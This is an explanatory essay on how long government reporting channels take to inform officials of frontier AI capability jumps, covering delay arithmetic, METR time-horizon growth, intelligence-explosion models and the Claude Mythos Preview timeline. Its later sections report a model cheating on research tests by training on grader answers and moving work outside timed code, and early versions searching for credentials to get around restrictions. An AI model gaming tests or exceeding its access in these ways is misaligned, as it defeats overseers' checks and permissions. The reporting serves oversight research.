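# Government reporting deadlines and the speed of AI capability jumps

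## The stages between a new capability and an informed official

Government reporting deadlines set how long an AI company legally has to tell a public office what its systems can do, or that something has gone wrong with them. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines frontier AI as the models at or near the state of the art, a subset of the general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task.

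Governments want reports from AI developers because they cannot see what happens inside the companies and because the systems change quickly. A capability jump is a large gain, within weeks or months, in what the best AI systems can do, whether it follows the long-run trend or exceeds it. Officials learn of a jump through a visibility channel, which is any regular way for a government to find out what a developer's AI systems can do or have done, such as a quarterly filing, an incident report, or a test that government staff run before a release. Each channel takes time, and the developer keeps improving its models in the meantime.

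The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may choose measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Faster reporting gives officials fresher evidence for this choice, but it does not settle which mistake is worse.

### One capability, from training to government

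A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The developer feeds a neural network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections (its "weights") to reduce its mistakes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a run can currently take three months or more. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can load and test while the run continues.

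Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably. A checkpoint can therefore have an ability before anyone has looked for it. Abilities can also appear after the main training run, since recent gains have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a problem.

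*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, includes a scenario in which a company's model suddenly gets much better at finding and exploiting security flaws in critical infrastructure. The company notices during a test partway through the training run and tells a coordinating office in government. That office passes the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result, finds it alarming and takes it to the National Security Council. The scenario doesn't include how long each step takes, which is needed to assess a reporting deadline. The following example is similar but adds invented dates.

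On day 0 a developer saves the first checkpoint in a training run that can break into a water utility's control systems without human help. Nobody at the company knows, because the team has planned its security tests for later in the run. The tests begin on day 21 and unexpectedly suggest that the model has this ability. The team repeats them with better tools to rule out a fluke, and on day 30 it accepts that the ability is real.

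On day 33 the company puts the model to work in-house, writing code and running experiments for its own researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development because the system is already doing useful work. Companies often deploy internally with fewer safeguards than they would put on a public product. Internal deployment also produces none of the independent evidence that follows a public release, such as user complaints, outside researchers' tests and press coverage, so what the government knows depends on what the company reports.

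On day 40 a government office receives the company's report. Someone logs it and looks for a specialist who can judge whether the test result means anything. The specialist asks the company for more detail, waits for the answer, and sends a note up through two layers of management. On day 52 the note reaches an official who can act on it, for example by ordering water utilities to fix the flaws or demanding tighter security around the model's weights. If the capability is grave enough, the right audience may be the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises that simulate the committee meeting to recommend a response to developments in frontier AI.

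### The delays and their sum

The story contains three delays. A fourth applies when the news is about an incident rather than a capability.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement delay | the capability exists in a model | the developer has measured it | 30 days |
| Discovery delay | an incident happens | the developer finds out | no incident |
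| Reporting delay | the developer has measured the capability or discovered the incident | a government office receives a report | 10 days |
| Handling delay | the office receives the report | the report reaches an official with power to act | 12 days |

The total delay is the sum of the delays that apply to the case:

*total delay = measurement delay (or discovery delay) + reporting delay + handling delay*

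For the water-utility capability, the total is 30 + 10 + 12 = 52 days. Internal deployment adds no time, but it means that from day 33 to day 52 the company is using the model internally, possibly for research toward its successor, while no official who could intervene knows what the model can do.

In the same example, the model breaks into a real utility's network on day 35 while working in-house. The company's logs record the break-in, an employee reads them on day 38, and the company includes the incident in the report it was already preparing. The discovery delay is 3 days, the reporting delay 2 and the handling delay 12, for a total of 17. The official learns of the incident and the capability behind it on the same day, after waiting 17 days for news of the first and 52 for news of the second. Anyone stating how long a government waited must therefore specify which event started the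 count.

How long discovery takes depends on how a company monitors its systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring: filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower analysis of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. If only the log review can catch an incident, the company won't discover it until the next review. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents occurred in commercial services, so the share may not apply to cases where an AI system breaks into someone else's network.

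A statutory deadline normally limits only the reporting delay. If a legislature gave developers one day to report instead of ten, the total delay would fall from 52 days to 43, or by about a sixth. The 30 days of measurement delay depend on how often the company tests its checkpoints and how good the tests are. The 12 days of handling delay depend on the government's staff and procedures.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, identified several problems in that last stage. It concluded that the American offices that might collect such reports lacked the staff to sort through larger numbers of them. Staff would also have to use their judgement to decide what to escalate, because the science of testing AI capabilities was not well established. And some capabilities did not fit any agency's remit well. An agency responsible for cyber risk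 could take a report about hacking, but it was less clear who should take a report that a model had become good at deceiving its supervisors. The federal order that governed reporting at the time is no longer in force, but none of these problems came from the order alone.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) separates a government's ability to detect a threat from its ability to respond, and illustrates the need for both with a scenario in which a company deploys a model internally to speed up its own AI research. Some employees are worried but do not know whom to contact. Some security officials have heard of the danger in general terms and rank it below the other threats they monitor. In that government, a report could reach the right official and still lead to no action. The paper proposes a dedicated unit that would alert national security advisers, emergency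 plans with agreed conditions for activating them, and regular drills. Drills would also show how long officials take to handle a report, before a real emergency occurs.

### Trigger, time limit and recipient

Every visibility channel has a trigger, a time limit and a recipient. The trigger is the event that starts the reporting deadline, such as the discovery of an incident or the end of a quarter. The time limit is how long the developer then has to report to the recipient, the office that gets the report. Public discussion tends to focus on the time limit, probably because numbers are easy to compare, but a channel with a short limit will still produce few reports if its trigger almost never occurs.

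A law might give developers 24 hours to report any incident in which a model has caused death or injury. In the original water-utility story, without the break-in, the model has hurt nobody. Neither the test result on day 30 nor the internal deployment on day 33 is an incident under that law, so the 24-hour period never begins. The company could keep the finding to itself for a year without breaking the law.

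Real laws have versions of this problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the duty to report depends on how the law defines an incident, and that a single clause can decide whether a developer must report an event that precedes any harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the reporting triggers in European and Californian rules and found that most require harm to have occurred. They argue that this is a problem because a developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm. It can observe a thief copying a model's weights, or a model helping a user with a weapon, but any resulting harm happens outside its systems.

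Gomez and colleagues also built a set of eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, and tried it on ten documented cases. Under the criteria, five cases needed an international response and two needed a lower-level alert. The other three were excluded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The researchers picked the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often real triggers would miss incidents. But even these criteria, which were written with under-detection in mind, left cases out. One remedy the researchers borrow from public health is a short list of events that a developer must always report, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Countries must similarly notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

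Looser triggers can produce too many reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies unsure of what counts will over-report to protect themselves and may overwhelm the offices that read the reports. A trigger that covers everything can therefore shorten the reporting delay but lengthen the handling delay, so the total delay may be no shorter.

Gradual change is even harder to catch, because there may be no single event to report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with more training, new tools and new connections to other systems. By March it may be a substantially different system. But if the rules let the company decide which adjustments matter, and it judges each one too small, it does not have to disclose the changes before its next scheduled disclosure.

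The trigger also affects how much of the reporting delay the law limits. The time limit runs from the trigger, but the reporting delay runs from the moment the developer knows about the capability. If the trigger is the end of a quarter, the time limit for reporting a result from the quarter's first week doesn't begin until nearly three months later.

A report can meet its deadline but fail to inform the officials who need it if it goes to an office that cannot judge it or act on it. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York frontier AI laws permit the receiving offices to pass reports to other parts of government. That permission does not require the offices to pass reports on by a set date.

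### When a delay is too long

Given the purpose of reporting, a delay is too long if capability changes materially before officials can respond, regardless of how many days the delay lasts.

Models improve a little all the time, so a change is material only if it would alter what a sensible official does. Suppose the official in the example decides on day 52 to have utilities repair the flaws that the model exploited. The repairs still help if the company's current model only finds the same flaws faster. But if it can now find new flaws faster than the utilities can install repairs, the official is acting on a description of a model that the company has already surpassed. Repairs also take time, so the relevant period runs past day 52 to the day the response takes effect.

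One can object that some responses stay useful as models improve. Tighter security around the weights, for example, is at least as useful for a stronger model as for a weaker one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also ties the time available to whether hostile actors know that the capability exists and whether they can get a model that has it. If a thief already has the weights, even a short delay may be too long, however slowly capability is growing. A delay that fails the test is therefore too long, but one that passes may still do damage for other reasons.

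How often a given delay is too long depends on how fast AI capability grows, and that rate may not hold steady. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would move from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Chan and colleagues call the fast end an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on the software-driven kind, where AI systems automate the software research that improves them, because a company can use a better system for that research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of factory building and other construction. They describe the evidence that this could happen as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could each slow it down. If it did happen, they expect progress to outpace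 normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses in advance. A 52-day delay that did little harm in an ordinary year could then span several generations of models.

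## How fast AI capability grows, and how to convert delay into growth

To judge whether a 52-day delay is long, an official has to know how much AI systems improve in 52 days. If a measure of capability doubles every D days, it doubles L/D times during a delay of L days, so:

*growth factor during the delay = 2^(L/D)*

In the water-utility example, L is 52 days. If D is 89 days, one of the estimates below, then L/D is 0.58, and 2^0.58 is about 1.5. The best models will therefore score on average about 50% higher on that measure when the note reaches the official than they did when the company saved the checkpoint. A law that cut the reporting delay from ten days to one would lower L to 43 days and the growth to about 40%.

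Solving for L gives the longest delay that keeps growth within a chosen factor G: L = D × log₂(G). With the same D, a government that wanted to act before capability grew by 25% would have about 29 days in total.

The formula needs a value for D, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

### METR's doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used series of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human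 time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It is also an average over uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

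*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table applies the formula to each result.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 52 days |
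| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 20% |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 32% |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 50% |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 34% |

The later readings come from *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and from *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

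The 89-day figure depends heavily on which tasks METR used. On the older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026, after publishing these doubling times, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. For current models, a range of three to four months is safer than any single value.

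A 50% longer time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty, so the formula should work better for today's models, whose time horizons are many hours long, than for those of 2024. But some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from models moving through the easier range, since METR put the time horizon of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at only about five minutes.

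### Models that outgrew the test

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few left. The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

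The uncertainty was already large before models reached that limit. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or about six months of progress at the 89-day rate. An official therefore can't tell from a single new measurement whether growth has sped up. METR also takes at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and skips some models.

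On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

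In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader case against the time-horizon trend. He argues that tests built from tasks a computer can mark favour clear-cut problems over the messy work people do. In OpenAI's internal data, he finds that the length of real research tasks AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. If he is right, the formula overstates how quickly AI research is becoming automated.

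The objection is weaker for hacking, the capability in the water-utility story. An attempt to break into a control system either works or fails, and developers can train models on tasks that give this kind of automatic feedback. The faster doubling times are probably the better guide for hacking, but they are probably too fast for research judgement.

### Growth on the Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth in the index is measured in points rather than doublings, so the growth during a delay is the yearly rise multiplied by the delay in years. For example, if the best score rose by 14 points a year, it would rise by about 2 points in 52 days.

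*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) interprets a point using Epoch's estimates of how the score rises with training compute. By those estimates, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 2 points would be worth about 36% more training compute.

Progress may have sped up recently. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

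Doubling the speed halves D, which squares the growth factor. If time horizons sped up by the same amount, growth over 52 days would rise from 50% to about 125%. Across METR's range, it would be about 70% to 240%. But METR's estimate comes from an index of tests and does not establish that time horizons sped up equally. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

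### Why steady growth reaches officials in steps

The formula describes a smooth curve, but capability becomes visible one model at a time. The table lists the models that set a new record among METR's estimates from April to December 2025. The estimates use the older task set, and the dates come from METR's update log.

| Model | Date added | Time horizon | Rise over previous record | Days since previous record |
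| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April | 56 min | | |
| o3 | 16 April | 94 min | 68% | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 20 July | 109 min | 16% | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 6 August | 138 min | 27% | 17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 min | 25% | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December | 289 min | 67% | 30 |

From the first row to the last, the record doubled every 109 days on average. At that rate, the formula predicts 39% growth in 52 days. But an official whose 52-day delay began on 7 August would have missed no growth, because GPT-5 still held the record when the delay ended. In the 52 days from 1 November, the record more than doubled, from 138 minutes to 289. Some of this unevenness is measurement error, as the estimates have wide margins. Even so, the formula gives only the average growth during a delay, and a particular delay may include no growth or two large jumps.

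METR's log also lists only public models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is much clearer with unreleased models included. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR's central estimate on the company's index was 1.9 because it included newer models not yet released. An official who relies on public results therefore sees each jump only after the developer has had the model for some time, and may also underestimate the current rate of growth.

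### A model in which the doubling time shrinks

So far D has been constant. In an intelligence explosion it would keep falling, because better AI systems would do the research that produces the next ones. Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly that could happen with an equation that economists use for innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β (beta) sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

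Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures how efficiently models run, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so E = kA for some constant k. If A instead measures how efficiently a company trains models, an improvement produces better researchers rather than more of them. They still assume E = kA in that case, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

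The automated workforce would start out very large. By one estimate, OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a research task that takes a person one working day, so this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

Replacing E with kA, and writing c for the constant k^λ, gives:

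*dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)*

Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. As the software improves, progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are averages of the central estimates that the researchers Ho and Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. They make r about 1.39 and λ − β 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimated time in which software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training. The fifth takes 1.5 months and the ninth about two weeks.

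Growth becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round up to nine and add the durations:

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months start when AI systems take over all AI research, which has not happened. Anthropic reported that in March 2026 its AI systems did 1% of its research and development largely on their own, with only broad human oversight, and that the share had reached 26% by August. Its staff told METR that the work still advances mainly through AI assistance. The calculation also ignores any shortage of computing power or data and holds r constant. A is software quality, so its 4.5-month doubling time can't be substituted for the 89-day doubling time for time horizons.

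### How much the 17 months could change

The central estimates of r for the three research areas run from 1.2 to 1.9. If β stays at 1.01, an r of 1.2 lengthens the 17 months to about 31, and an r of 1.9 shortens them to about 9. The 90% intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress slows even if every researcher is automated.

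Chan and colleagues describe why the estimates of r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so the estimates may attribute some hardware gains to software, which would make r too high. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low. Economists have tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates it is used to predict here.

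The starting rate matters too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency across all stages of development improves by a factor of 3.5 or 10 a year. The first doubling would then take 6.6 or 3.6 months, and the 17 months would become about 25 or 14. For planning, the model's prediction is one to three years after full automation if r is near the central estimates, but the same data are consistent with no acceleration.

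A shortage of computing power could also stop the process. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Millions of automated researchers would have to share those machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much looser if small experiments predict large runs well enough, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

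### The time it takes to build each generation

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each gain in software quality immediately sped up the search for the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this leaves out the generation time, the time one round of improvements takes to feed into the next. If Chan and colleagues' series of doublings continued for ever, it would reach infinite software quality after about 19 months, which they acknowledge is impossible. Ord shows that reaching infinite quality in a finite time would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

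He thinks this very unlikely, because training and testing a model will always take some minimum time. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, while a large training run can now take three months or more. To stay on that schedule, developers would have to shorten their runs, rely on improvements to existing models, or achieve more than one doubling with each new model. In the last case, officials would see fewer and larger steps.

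AI progress can accelerate dangerously even if each generation takes some minimum time. Ord's proof rules out infinite growth in finite time, but growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replace people, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements run out. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

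Ord also shows why governments should be wary of declaring that an explosion has or has not begun. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole course of development, so a few months of measurements can support either view but cannot settle the question. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times. He considers time horizons a poor indicator because a model could reach an infinite one merely by becoming perfectly reliable at a narrow set of tasks.

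### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, a 1% improvement in algorithms changes how hard the next discovery is and makes AI systems more capable, which helps them do research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if these two effects together raise the speed of improvement by more than 1%.

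They calculate that the feedback can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, so the feedback is too weak, although they find that it has been strengthening.

The 9% is rough because it rests on engineers' reports of how much faster they work with AI, which are hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR regarded this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

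The result is compatible with the 17-month calculation because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the research, and Chan and colleagues model what happens once people do none of it. METR later found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which suggests that the gap is narrowing but doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold, since its computing power was also growing.

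### Forecasts of when it might happen

Expert forecasts vary by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence, usually a less demanding milestone, in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full automation of AI research less than a year away.

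Part of the spread comes from people forecasting different things. The survey covered all human tasks, including physical ones, while Chan and colleagues' model requires only AI research to be automated, which could happen much earlier. But Sarma and colleagues found large disagreements even among people who had similar training, worked in the same organisations and looked at the same data.

Survey forecasts have also changed quickly. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before. We could also infer little about takeoff speed from a late date, because researchers who expect full automation in the 2040s could still expect it to set off an explosion in AI capability within months.

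## The delay before a developer knows what it has trained

In the water-utility example, measurement took 30 of the 52 days, more than the reporting and handling delays combined.

### From checkpoint to accepted result

Testing a checkpoint costs staff time and computing power, so developers do it in rounds. Suppose a company runs a round every T days, and a new ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two rounds. The average wait for the next round is then T/2. Running the tests and confirming the result takes a further A days. If each round has only a probability p of detecting the ability, the company also goes through an average of (1 − p)/p unsuccessful rounds first:

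*average measurement delay = T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p + A*

If testing rounds start every 30 days, testing and confirmation take nine days as in the example, and the tests never miss, the average delay is 24 days. If the tests detect the ability only half the time, the average rises to 54 days, and testing twice as often would cut that to about 32. The formula can underestimate the delay because it gives each round a fresh chance of detecting the ability, whereas a test that doesn't suit the ability will miss it every time.

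Developers also have to keep testing a model after the main training run, which takes months, because an ability may first appear in post-training, the later stages that turn the model into a usable assistant.

The delay depends largely on which tests the developer chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that automated tests are quick enough to run on several snapshots of a model. Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, takes longer, as do trials that measure how much the model helps people with a task. Anthropic therefore ran its slow biological-weapons tests on an earlier snapshot, which gave it results sooner than waiting for the finished model would have. It then used the automated tests to check that the final model had comparable abilities.

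Staff also have to draw out the model's full performance, which researchers call elicitation. They use a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide an ability, and they give the model tools and rewrite their prompts after failures. The scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work, can greatly change the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark.

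Computing budgets matter in the same way. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's hacking performance was still improving when the model reached their limit on how much text it could process. It failed within that limit to break through a simulated operational-technology network, the kind of system that controls a water utility's pumps. Nobody can tell from that result whether it would have succeeded with a larger budget.

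The developer then checks the results. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had cheated in two research tests, once by training on the answers that the grader used and once by moving its work outside the part of the program that the test timed. The company threw out the affected runs, and people reviewed the top-scoring runs by hand. It also found a bug that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could normally take in at once, and repeated the tests of Opus 4.6 to see whether the scores changed. The volume of data adds to the work. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one time-horizon measurement uses about 230 tasks and typically eight attempts at each, so evaluators have roughly 1,800 runs to score before they can fit a curve.

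The last step is sign-off. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment.

### When safety frameworks require tests

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Under the February 2026 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report covering its models, and it publishes a system card with each major release. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model as it trains, and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and on trends during training.

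This schedule depends on the company's models and sets no fixed number of days between tests, and the company has to publish an update only if it releases a model. Checks before internal deployment have been lighter. Anthropic used to let staff work with a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before wide internal use, and it plans to do the same for future models.

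The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers' safety practices and finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Either gap can lengthen the measurement delay, because staff can keep debating whether a result counts as dangerous if the framework sets no numerical threshold or doesn't say who decides.

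A fixed maximum interval would at least cap the wait for the next test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and two colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report test scores for their internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At METR's fastest doubling time, time horizons can double within 90 days, so the proposal relies heavily on the "major update" trigger. That leaves the company to judge which updates are major, the weakness that Kwon and Casper identified in rules about gradual change. Charnock and colleagues also concede that the tests they suggest are hard to run reliably and may soon be too easy for the best models.

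### The public dates for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release, largely because of its hacking skills. The table shows what outsiders can reconstruct from the system card and METR.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after internal use began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First checkpoint with the new hacking ability | not public | before or after, unknown |
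| 24-hour review | shortly before 24 February, exact time not public | about −1 |
| First version available for internal use | 24 February | 0 |
| METR's evaluation | March, exact days not public | 5 to 35 |
| First contact with officials | not public | unknown |
| Announcement and system card | 7 April | 42 |
| METR's published estimate | 8 May | 73 |

Nobody outside the company can calculate the measurement delay from these dates, because neither its start nor its end is public. Before 24 February, signs during training had persuaded Anthropic that the model would be very capable in general. By 7 April, the company also knew that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic could have learned this at any point in the 42 days between those dates, or earlier.

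The dates show how long the public waited. If time horizons double every 89 days to four months, they grow by 27% to 39% in 42 days and by 51% to 77% in 73 days. By the time METR published its independent measurement, Anthropic had therefore been using the model for more than half a doubling time.

According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of the model during a limited period in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was published 38 to 68 days after the evaluation. Anthropic had used METR's findings in its own risk assessment by 7 April, so it knew of them at least a month before the public saw the estimate.

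Officials may have known sooner, because Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and took their results into account before it published the system card. The date of the first contact is not known, so the officials' head start could have been several weeks or only a few days.

Even an outsider with good access can end up assessing the wrong model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview eight days into that period, so a different model probably became its most capable while the assessment was under way.

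### Why the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour

The review looked mainly for signs that the model might act against the company from inside its systems. A team from three departments ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and research leadership approved internal use.

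Anthropic later admitted that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only as staff used the model under monitoring. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, such as searching elsewhere on the system for credentials when they lacked the login details for a service.

The rarity of this behaviour partly explains the delay. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, a test with 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of containing none. The company would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some of the dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. Even at 0.0002%, the company would need about 1.5 million responses for the same 95% chance.

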